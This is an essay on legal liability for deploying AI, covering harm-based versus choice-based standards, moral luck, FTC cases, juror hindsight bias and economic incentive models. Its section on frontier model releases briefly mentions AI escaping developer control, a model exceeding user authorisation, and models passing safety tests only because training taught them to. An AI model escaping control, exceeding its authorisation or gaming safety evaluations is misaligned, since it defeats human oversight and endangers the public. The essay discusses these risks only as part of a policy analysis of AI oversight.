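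A choice-based standard depends on what the clinic should have known at the time, so a woman whose clinic missed her cancer in 2022 can't rely on results from January 2026. A clinic that read the results in 2026 would still need reasonable time to buy the software and test it on its own machines.

### What would the unused tool have found?

A patient who proves that a clinic should have used AI must still prove that using it would have helped her. Berz mentions that English judges have sometimes accepted that negligence caused the harm when it doubled the patient's risk, provided that the data are complete and sound. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists working without AI missed 26.2% of cancers, and radiologists supported by AI missed 19.5%. On these figures, refusing AI raised the risk of a missed cancer by about a third, which is far from doubling it.

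The chance that the refusal harmed a patient also depends on how much the two groups' errors overlap. If the AI-supported radiologists would have caught every cancer that the two radiologists caught, only 6.7 of the 26.2 percentage points were avoidable. A woman whose cancer the two radiologists missed would then have a 26% chance of having been harmed by the refusal, so she would lose her case. That chance is higher if the AI-supported radiologists would have missed some of the cancers that the two radiologists caught, but it exceeds 50% only if they would have missed at least 9% of them.

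She might do better with evidence about her own scan. Clyde & Co warn that it may be hard to reconstruct what proper use of AI would have produced, but a clinic normally keeps its mammograms, and an expert could run the same version of the software on hers. A triage patient could not do this if her nurse wrote down only two words about her symptoms.

### When only users of AI pay

Under a choice-based standard, a hospital can in principle be liable both for using a bad tool and for refusing a good one. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* presents this as a trap for doctors. In England the risk is smaller than the title suggests, because *Bolam* can protect either choice. Where custom still sets the standard, refusing is legally safer, as Price and colleagues found for doctors who receive unorthodox AI advice.

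A harm-based rule can favour refusal much more strongly. If courts apply strict liability to triage software but negligence to nurses, a hospital whose software misses 80 patients pays for all 80, while a neighbouring hospital that refused the software and whose nurses miss 100 pays only for the careless misses. The injuries to the 20 additional patients are just as real, but no rule attributes them to the refusal. Those patients are also less likely to sue, because they may never learn that a better tool existed.

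The imbalance arises because the rule attaches liability to using AI and treats not using it as the default. The EU AI Act is similarly one-sided, since its duties for deployers apply only to those who use a system, although it does not make them liable for every error.

Lawmakers could remove the imbalance by making hospitals pay for every illness they miss, whether a nurse or a program missed it. That would extend strict liability to a large part of ordinary medicine. Justice Utter's approach in *Helling* is narrower and would make doctors pay without fault only when they had not given a simple, harmless and definitive test. But a judge who applied it to AI would first have to judge the hospital's choice, by deciding which tools were good enough that the hospital should have been using them.

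## Should a bad decision be punished when no one is hurt?

Two hospitals buy the same triage tool in the same week. It saves each of them very little, and neither looks at its error rates. Each uses it on 500 patients and then drops it. If the tool causes one extra death per 1,000 patients, each hospital has about a 39% chance of at least one death caused by the tool. The chance that such deaths occur at only one of the hospitals is about 48%. In that case, a bereaved family can sue that hospital for millions of dollars, but nobody can sue the other, although its managers made the same decision with the same information.

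This difference comes from the harm trigger. Its defenders think tort law has no role until there is an injury to repair, while its critics think it makes legal blame depend on luck.

### Why tort law waits for an injury

The classic statement of the defence comes from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards in New York pushed a man onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel, which contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded and knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. The court held, by four votes to three, that she had no claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." The guards may have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but they had no reason to foresee any danger to her.

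Cardozo argued that a plaintiff must show a wrong to herself, not just to someone else or to the public at large. This doesn't quite settle the case of the hospital that deployed a bad triage tool and, by luck, hurt no one, because its managers were careless towards their own patients, the people the tool endangered.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky supply the missing step in *Unrealized Torts* (2002). They understand the duty of care as a duty not to injure people through carelessness, so a careless hospital that injures nobody has not yet committed a tort against anybody. Criminal law punishes attempts, but tort law generally doesn't. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

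1. Tort law lets a person obtain redress from someone who has wronged her.
2. Carelessness wrongs a person in this sense only if it injures her.
3. The second hospital injured nobody.
4. So none of its patients has a claim.

Most of the dispute is over the second premise. The first premise also limits the argument's scope, because a rule about who may obtain redress doesn't determine whether the state may fine the hospital.

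There is also a practical argument for punishing only decisions that hurt someone. A large hospital makes thousands of purchases a year, and courts could not review them all. Requiring an injury keeps the number of cases manageable and means the plaintiff has a reason to sue and some knowledge of what happened. It also spares people from having to justify every unwise act to a judge.

Injury is a crude filter, though. In the example, it misses 61% of the hospitals that made the same bad decision, and it would miss more if the deaths were rarer. Legislatures already accept that some carelessness needs a different filter. Police can charge a speeding driver who gets home safely, without reviewing everyone's driving.

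### The objection from luck

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named the problem of moral luck in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel compares drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement. One kills a pedestrian and another finds the pavement empty, and we blame the first far more. Yet we also believe people deserve blame only for what they control, and neither driver controlled who was walking there. Nagel didn't think we could simply give up either belief.

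Applied to the hospitals, the argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame only for what they control.
2. Both groups of managers controlled the same things and chose the same way.
3. So they deserve the same blame.
4. Legal liability should follow blame.

A defender of the harm trigger can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Damages compensate a bereaved family, and a hospital can owe compensation without being morally worse than a neighbouring hospital. Williams's own example supports this. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel a regret that a bystander won't, and we would think less of him if he didn't. The death changes what he owes the family, though not how well he drove.

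This reply works for compensation, but it doesn't justify letting the second hospital off entirely or making punitive damages depend on whether someone died.

Jeremy Waldron, in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995), objects that a person can owe damages far out of proportion to their fault. In his example, two drivers glance at a shop window for a moment. One drives on without incident, and the other hits a motorcyclist, who sues for $5 million. One solution is to separate compensation from fault. Since 1974 New Zealand has paid people injured in accidents from a public scheme and has barred most lawsuits for compensation. Under such a scheme, the bereaved family would be paid at once, and a regulator could treat the two hospitals alike.

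David Lewis suggested another reply in 1989, writing about attempted crimes. Punishing only those who succeed is like a lottery in which everyone who makes the same attempt runs the same risk of punishment. The hospitals faced an equal chance of having to pay, so in one sense the law treated them equally. But few people would accept a judge who found two hospitals equally careless and tossed a coin to choose which should pay. The lottery seems tolerable mainly because the hospital that loses has a grieving family to compensate, which is the argument from repair again.

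A more modest defence is that harm is evidence of carelessness, though often weak evidence. Suppose a court thinks a hospital is equally likely to have kept its nurses, who miss 1.0% of patients, or adopted the tool, which misses 1.2%. Learning that one particular patient was missed should raise the probability that the hospital adopted the tool from 50% to only about 55%. People tend to infer much more than this from a bad result, which psychologists call outcome bias.

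### Is exposure to risk an injury?

Some legal philosophers think the lucky hospital's patients were harmed. Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk harms her, separately from any injury that follows. People have an interest in being safe, and they spend money to reduce dangers that will probably never hurt them. Similarly, a thief who steals a lottery ticket has taken something of value even if the ticket would have lost.

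Critics such as Stephen Perry answer that a risk that never leads to harm leaves a person's life unchanged. A patient who went home well from the second hospital has the same health, money and prospects as if the tool had never existed. On this view, the one-in-a-thousand figure describes how often people like her die, not damage to her. The lottery comparison is also imperfect, because she could have sold a ticket before the draw.

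Making hospitals pay patients for risk would also have odd results. If a death is valued at $5 million, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is worth $5,000, so each hospital would owe its 500 patients $2.5 million, and the two would pay the same. But if the first hospital also paid the family for the death, hospitals would pay twice the harm they cause on average. If it didn't, the family would receive $5,000 for a death, the same as a patient who went home well. Few people who want the hospitals treated equally would want that.

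John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) avoids part of this difficulty by arguing that imposing a risk can wrong people by taking away their safe options. Someone who lays traps on a path takes away the safe ways of crossing it, even if the next walker misses them all. Similarly, the patients thought they were going to a properly run triage desk, but the managers had removed that option without telling them. Since every activity carries some risk, Oberdiek objects only to risks that the person imposing them can't justify. Deciding whether a risk was justified means examining the hospital's reasons, as a choice-based standard does.

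His account explains why patients who learned of the purchase could reasonably be angry. It gives them a good claim to an explanation and a change of practice, but it is less clear why they should also receive money.

### Claims that courts allow early

American courts sometimes let people recover money before an illness appears. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), a town's landfill had contaminated the water of 339 New Jersey residents. The state's Supreme Court refused damages for their increased risk of disease, which nobody could quantify, but allowed about $8.2 million for yearly medical checks. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), however, the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for monitoring to a railway worker who had breathed asbestos dust but had no symptoms, partly because tens of millions of people might bring similar claims.

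Medical monitoring suits some AI errors well. Suppose a clinic learns that it used faulty software to read the mammograms of 2,000 women. It still has the images, and a second reading at $50 each would cost $100,000. The women can claim that definite expense, and the second reading may prevent injuries. But monitoring doesn't help triage patients whose danger has passed.

Courts usually apply the loss-of-chance doctrine after the patient has died or become worse, so it covers less than its name suggests. English law is stricter. Malcolm Gregg's doctor wrongly told him that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months and cut his chance of a ten-year recovery from 42% to 25%. He was still alive when the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). He would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment,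 and the majority refused to treat the lost chance itself as the injury.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about careless software, shows how firmly the US Supreme Court holds that people must be harmed before they can sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold an alert that marked customers as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, based only on their first and last names. A car dealer saw the alert and refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false alert.

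The court ruled by five votes to four that only 1,853 of the consumers could claim damages in federal court, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in its files. Justice Kavanaugh compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. Congress had given consumers a right to sue over inaccurate files, but the majority held that federal courts can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete injury. A serious and imminent risk of harm can justify a court order to stop the conduct. State courts set their own rules, so some may hear claims that federal courts must turn away.

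### Regulators can act on likely harm

Governments face fewer of these limits. EU regulators will be able to fine a hospital for breaching its duties under the AI Act even if no patient has been hurt. British safety law already works this way. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, where inspectors had found dangerous bacteria in the cooling system. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had breathed in the bacteria, because the museum had exposed the public to a possible danger.

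In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an unfair business practice that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Weighing benefits makes this test close to a choice-based standard, though the FTC judges the practice and doesn't need to prove what the managers were thinking.

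How likely the injury has to be is still uncertain. The FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory, after a file on about 9,300 patients turned up on a file-sharing network, though no patient was known to have suffered identity theft. A federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce, but did not settle what "likely" means.

The FTC's best-known case about a decision to deploy AI concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system alerted staff when it matched a shopper's face to a watchlist. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked its first vendor for test results. That vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. An internal presentation in favour of expanding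 the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". By the time Rite Aid changed vendors, its own staff had seen many false matches, but it again bought a system without evidence of accuracy.

These allegations are about a careless choice, and the lucky hospital's managers could face nearly all of them. But the Rite Aid case also involved alleged harm. The FTC alleged that staff acting on false matches followed shoppers, searched them, publicly accused them of theft, called the police on them and ordered them out, sometimes without their medicines. It also alleged that staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and that they called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture that staff described as a white woman with blonde hair.

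The FTC claimed that Rite Aid's practices "caused or were likely to cause" substantial injury, which let its case cover more than the shoppers who had complained. This mattered because staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, so nobody could count the people they had wrongly confronted. If the FTC had needed to prove each injury, Rite Aid would have benefited from its poor records.

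Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years, according to the FTC. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* explains that if the company later wants to use such systems for certain purposes, it must first set up a programme to monitor the risks. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* quotes the company's reply that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and had ended a limited pilot more than three years earlier. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case shows that the FTC will bring this kind of claim but is weak authority for acting where nobody has been hurt.

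### When a developer decides to release a model

The argument from repair depends on someone being able to repair the harm. A hospital can pay a bereaved family, and although money is a poor substitute for a life, it is still worth something to them. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped its developer's control for good, there might be no court able to award damages and no company able to pay them. Waiting for the injury would then defeat the purpose that Goldberg and Zipursky give to tort law. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

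Developers already base release decisions on risk, without waiting for someone to be hurt, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, for a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

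In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. The company is also working towards safety cases, a method from aviation and nuclear power in which the operator must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

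A safety case would give outsiders a record of the developer's reasons, written before anyone knew the result, which the hospital managers never produced. It also moves the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that going ahead is acceptable.

The company still decides whether its own argument is good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, cites testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

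OpenAI also held back a new model in September 2026 after it fell short in safety tests, including tests of whether it stayed within what users had authorised. Among the researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli thought it odd that anyone debated this, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how the company reached it. No future event can show whether OpenAI was right, because the harm the model might have done will never occur, so anyone assessing the decision has to examine the reasons for it.

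Outsiders have begun to do this at Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended aims was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

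On that reading, Anthropic was like the lucky hospital in that the result was acceptable for a reason that had little to do with the quality of its precautions. That reason will weaken as models improve. A harm-based standard could not reveal this, because nothing had gone wrong.

The same risk report disclosed a plainer failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company handled its contractors' conversations for eleven months without the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. Nobody could sue over the missing filters alone, because a plaintiff would have to be injured and then trace the injury to one of the 133 million chats.

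Reviewing decisions in advance also has a serious weakness, because reviewers may not be able to tell good reasons from bad ones. The hospital's critics can compare 1.2% with 1.0%, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may pass a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests.

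Access to evidence is a further problem. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a similar scheme for METR and three other groups to examine OpenAI's models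 and safeguards from inside the company.

The law has started to penalize some of these decisions. Under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework, whether or not anyone is injured. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how its practices match the act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Because developers write their own frameworks, a company that promises less can comply more easily, and the state judges whether it kept its promises more than whether the release was wise.

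The European Commission has more power to question the release itself. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and how they changed their risk assessments afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners and researchers want it to be ready to go as far as fining developers and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

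## Do jurors and judges keep the decision apart from its outcome?

Because of the harm trigger, jurors usually apply a choice-based standard after someone has been injured. The standard works only if they can set the injury aside when judging the decision. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1970s and have mostly found that people are bad at it.

### Two biases

Knowing the outcome can distort a judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how likely it was, or how easily someone could have foreseen it. Outcome bias makes them think less of a decision that turned out badly, even when they know exactly how risky it was. A juror with hindsight bias would think the triage tool must have looked dangerous before the hospital bought it. A juror with outcome bias would accept that it misses 1.2% of patients, but think worse of the purchase because one of them died.

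Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tried to isolate the effect of a decision's outcome on how people judge the decision. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when told the man survived and −0.05 when told he died. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller.

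The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should affect the rating. Seven said no but still rated the successful decisions higher. Another 40 students rated gambles, where nobody could have known more than the odds. They rated a man's choice to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be evidence about a doctor's decision when we don't know what the doctor knew. But they had told the students everything the doctor knew, so the death gave the students no further evidence about the decision.

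The original bypass study had only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the case. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. Most participants also thought that the outcome *should* count when judging the decision. Only 44 said it should not, and they still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Some people may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which a doctor should consider. If they understood it as intended, a judge who tells jurors to ignore the outcome is asking most of them to ignore something they think should count.

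### The city that didn't hire a bridge operator

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. In their case, a city had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch it in winter, when ice or debris might jam under it and dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so under the Hand formula the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. The participants, 76 Stanford students, estimated that chance from about half an hour of recorded testimony.

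One group of 25 heard the evidence as a planning committee, and 24% voted to hire the operator. A second group of 26 heard almost the same evidence as jurors, who were also told that the city had decided against an operator and that a barge had jammed under the bridge and flooded a bakery. Of these, 58% found the city negligent. A third group of 25 heard the same trial, but the judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of other ways events could have gone. Of these, 56% still found the city negligent, so the warning hardly helped.

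The experiment doesn't prove that the committee was right, because people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet happened. But the testimony favours the committee's view. The river had run dangerously high in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, so the rate would have been below the threshold even if it had flooded in all five. Ice or a loose barge might still have caused a flood in another year.

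Unlike real jurors, the students decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had to prove the case, an instruction that might have led some to side with the city. A trial also invites people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski think these differences are too small to explain the gap.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study in which Oeberst and Goeckenjan found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence.

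Judges may also treat a machine differently from a person. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2021), 933 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one and treated the injuries the self-driving vehicle caused as more serious. If judges feel the same about triage software, they could judge a hospital more harshly for a missed illness simply because it had used the software in place of nurses.

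### Doctors who follow or refuse AI advice

People seem more accepting of AI when a doctor stays in charge. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read one version of a story in which a hospital's AI tool recommended a drug dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The tool recommended either the standard dose or an unusual dose five times as large, and her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

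Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and doctors, since German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
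|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, refused | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, refused | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The third row is surprising. On Price and colleagues' reading of the law, a doctor who refuses unusual advice and gives standard care is safe from liability. Americans surveyed in 2020 thought this doctor slightly less reasonable than one who followed the unusual advice. In the later samples, ratings of the two doctors were statistically equivalent. Doctors may therefore have less to fear from following unusual advice from software than Price and colleagues expected, though one cancer case judged without lawyers, experts or deliberation is weak support for legal advice.

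Both experiments tested how a doctor responds to advice from a tool the hospital already uses routinely. Tobia and colleagues warn that their results do not cover doctors who receive no AI advice, and Tacconelli and colleagues leave to future research whether hospitals should adopt such tools.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Hindsight is a particular problem in radiology because the scan still exists at trial. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend a missed abnormality. Once someone points it out, even jurors can see it, and they wonder why a trained specialist didn't.

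Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without any AI. Participants were more lenient when the AI had also missed it, or when they learned how often the AI made errors.

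The error rates matter because jurors see only the disagreements that ended badly. The triage tool's urgent markings are correct 40% of the time, so a nurse who overruled them at random would be right 60% of the time, but only her wrong decisions could lead to a lawsuit. A juror who doesn't know how often the markings are wrong sees a nurse who ignored a correct warning.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the way radiologists work with the AI affects how people judge them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, published in March 2026, reports the result. The 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist dismissed the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the warning, compared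 with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning.

This supports a choice-based standard more than the earlier experiments do, because participants distinguished between the two procedures even though the injury was the same. Even so, more than half would have found against the more careful radiologist. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026). Hospitals choose these procedures, so the experiment comes closer than the others to testing a hospital's own decisions. But participants judged the radiologist, not the hospital's decision to buy the software.

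### Blaming the software

Jurors may also overlook the decision to deploy because they blame the AI itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a scam with a cloned voice or software that deleted a firm's data. Participants assigned a percentage of the fault to the victim, the person using the AI, the company offering it and the AI system. The researchers call that company the deployer, though under the EU AI Act it would often be the provider.

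Of the 190 people whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that software isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three participants had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their shares. The third changed the split to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user.

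In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would recover $90,000 under the first juror's split and $75,000 under the third's, although the victim behaved the same way. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this came from dividing the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, as American courts often do when a party can't pay. After allowing for this, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

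Participants blamed the AI most often in the two stories that the researchers had written to make the company partly responsible. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the firm's data and gave the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This participant judged the deletion and ignored the company's earlier decision to offer a system that could delete files without asking. Jurors can therefore overlook a careless decision when the machine's error is vivid, as well as mistake a sound decision for a careless one because of outcome bias.

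Nguyen and colleagues suggest a form of joint and several liability, under which a victim may collect the full award from any one defendant who was careless in deploying or using generative AI. With the third juror's figures, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the company instead of its 30% share. The rule would not restore the $15,000 the victim lost when that juror shifted blame to them.

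### The experiment that is missing

Someone was harmed in every version of the medical and generative AI stories, so these experiments can't show how much the harm swayed people. They tested a doctor's response to advice, a radiologist's procedure, or the division of fault for an AI system's output, and none isolated the decision to deploy.

An experiment could vary both the quality of the decision and its outcome by giving each participant a hospital's file on an AI triage tool. In the sound version, the managers checked the tool's error rates, and it frees $150 of nursing time per patient. In the poor version, they checked nothing, and it frees $30. Participants would also learn one of three things: the hospital is still deciding, it has used the tool on 50 patients without a miss, or it has used the tool on 50 patients and one died after the tool missed her sepsis. All participants would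 then judge whether it was reasonable to use this tool for this job.

If people can judge the decision separately from its outcome, their answers will depend heavily on the file and hardly at all on the ending. Researchers would need nearly 400 people per version, or about 2,300 for all six, to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, such as 50% against 60%. Repeating the experiment with the tool replaced by newly hired nurses who make the same errors would double the total, but would show whether people judge the choice of a machine more harshly than the choice of a person.

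### Splitting the trial

Courts often decide liability and damages in separate stages, but jurors in the first stage still know that someone was injured. The legal scholars Wexler and Schopp proposed going further in psychiatric malpractice cases, by having the jury decide whether the defendant was negligent without hearing about the result. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete solution, but that it would be very hard to arrange and had no precedent. Jurors would also guess that something had gone wrong, because people rarely sue over decisions that turned out well.

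This method suits a decision to deploy AI better than it suits most medical decisions. The hospital bought the tool for 10,000 patients a year, so a jury could hear about its error rates, cost and alternatives without hearing about the plaintiff. But jurors can hardly judge how a nurse treated one patient without learning about that patient.

Hiding the injury also removes some evidence. This matters little when the hospital knows the tool's error rates, because one missed patient adds almost no information about them. But if nobody measured those rates, the injury may be one of the few clues to how dangerous the tool was, and hiding it would help a hospital that didn't check.

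A simpler option is a verdict form that makes jurors write down how else events might have turned out. The laboratory methods that reduced hindsight bias made people come up with reasons the outcome could have been different, and the judge's warning in the bridge experiment did not require this. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested the form but did not test it, and they knew of no technique that removes the bias completely.

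### Records made at the time

A deployer can also write down its reasons before anyone knows the result. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable. The radiology experiments give this advice some support, since people who saw the AI's error rates were more lenient. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research in which people showed less outcome bias after their attention was drawn to the decision-maker's intentions.

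A good record mainly establishes what the managers knew. It won't reliably remove outcome bias, because the result swayed participants in the bypass experiments even though they knew the exact risk of death.

A record can hurt a careful deployer too. In the bridge case, the city's disaster commission had written a memorandum on hazards including car accidents, boat collisions and floods. After a flood, a plaintiff's lawyer would read out the part about floods. A hospital that had written "we expect about 120 missed illnesses a year" would have to explain that sentence to a bereaved family. Managers who expect this may write less, or write mainly for a future jury.

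### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a defendant from liability if it has met certain conditions. For AI, the condition could be a documented assessment before deployment. American company law has a similar protection, the business judgment rule, under which courts generally don't second-guess directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith.

Such a rule limits hindsight bias by giving jurors less to judge, but how much it helps depends on what it requires. If a hospital only has to complete an assessment, it could record that the tool saves $30 per patient and adds $100 of harm, buy it anyway and be safe from lawsuits. If the assessment has to be reasonable, jurors will decide whether it was after a patient has been injured, and hindsight bias will again affect their judgment. In either case, some patients would lose claims they should have won.

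Milder protections may not work either. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) modelled auditors who check more than they should because they expect judges to have hindsight bias. In their model, capping the auditors' liability, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, generally doesn't solve the problem.

A safe harbour could instead set a measurable test. A hospital might qualify, for example, if it had run the tool silently beside its nurses for three months and the tool had missed no more patients than they did. Jurors would have little to interpret, but lawmakers would have to write a separate test for each use of AI. The hospital test would also exclude a hospital whose tool misses slightly more patients but frees $150 of nursing time for each.

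## Which standard gives deployers better incentives?

Liability rules affect patients before a jury hears any case, because hospital managers consider future lawsuits when they choose tools. Economists compare these rules by the decisions they encourage. By this test, a good rule leads an organisation that cares only about its own money to do what is best overall, counting its victims' losses as well as its own gains.

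Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) is the standard comparison of the two rules. Its model leaves out fairness, legal costs and people's dislike of risk, and assumes that courts make no mistakes. Several of these simplifications matter a great deal for AI, but the difference between the rules is easiest to see in this simple model.

### Care and activity

The care level is how carefully someone carries out an activity, and the activity level is how much of it they do. A motorist chooses how attentively to drive and also how many miles. Let x be what a deployer spends on care each time it uses a system, and z the number of times it uses it. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, and an accident causes harm h. If b(z) is the total benefit of using the system z times, the best outcome for everyone together maximises

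b(z) − z[x + p(x)h]

The bracket is the full cost of one use, care plus expected harm. The best level of care, x*, minimizes that cost. The deployer should then add uses until one more is worth exactly x* + p(x*)h.

Suppose a firm runs delivery robots and can spend nothing, $1 or $3 on checks before each trip. The chance of injuring a pedestrian on that trip is then 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. If an injury costs $20,000, the checks and expected harm add up to $4, $3 or $4 a trip, so the $1 check is best. The firm has three possible routes, with 1,000 trips a day on each. Before these costs, a trip is worth $8 to the firm on the first route, $5 on the second and $2 on the third. The firm should run the first two routes but not the third, where it would lose $1 a trip even with the best check.

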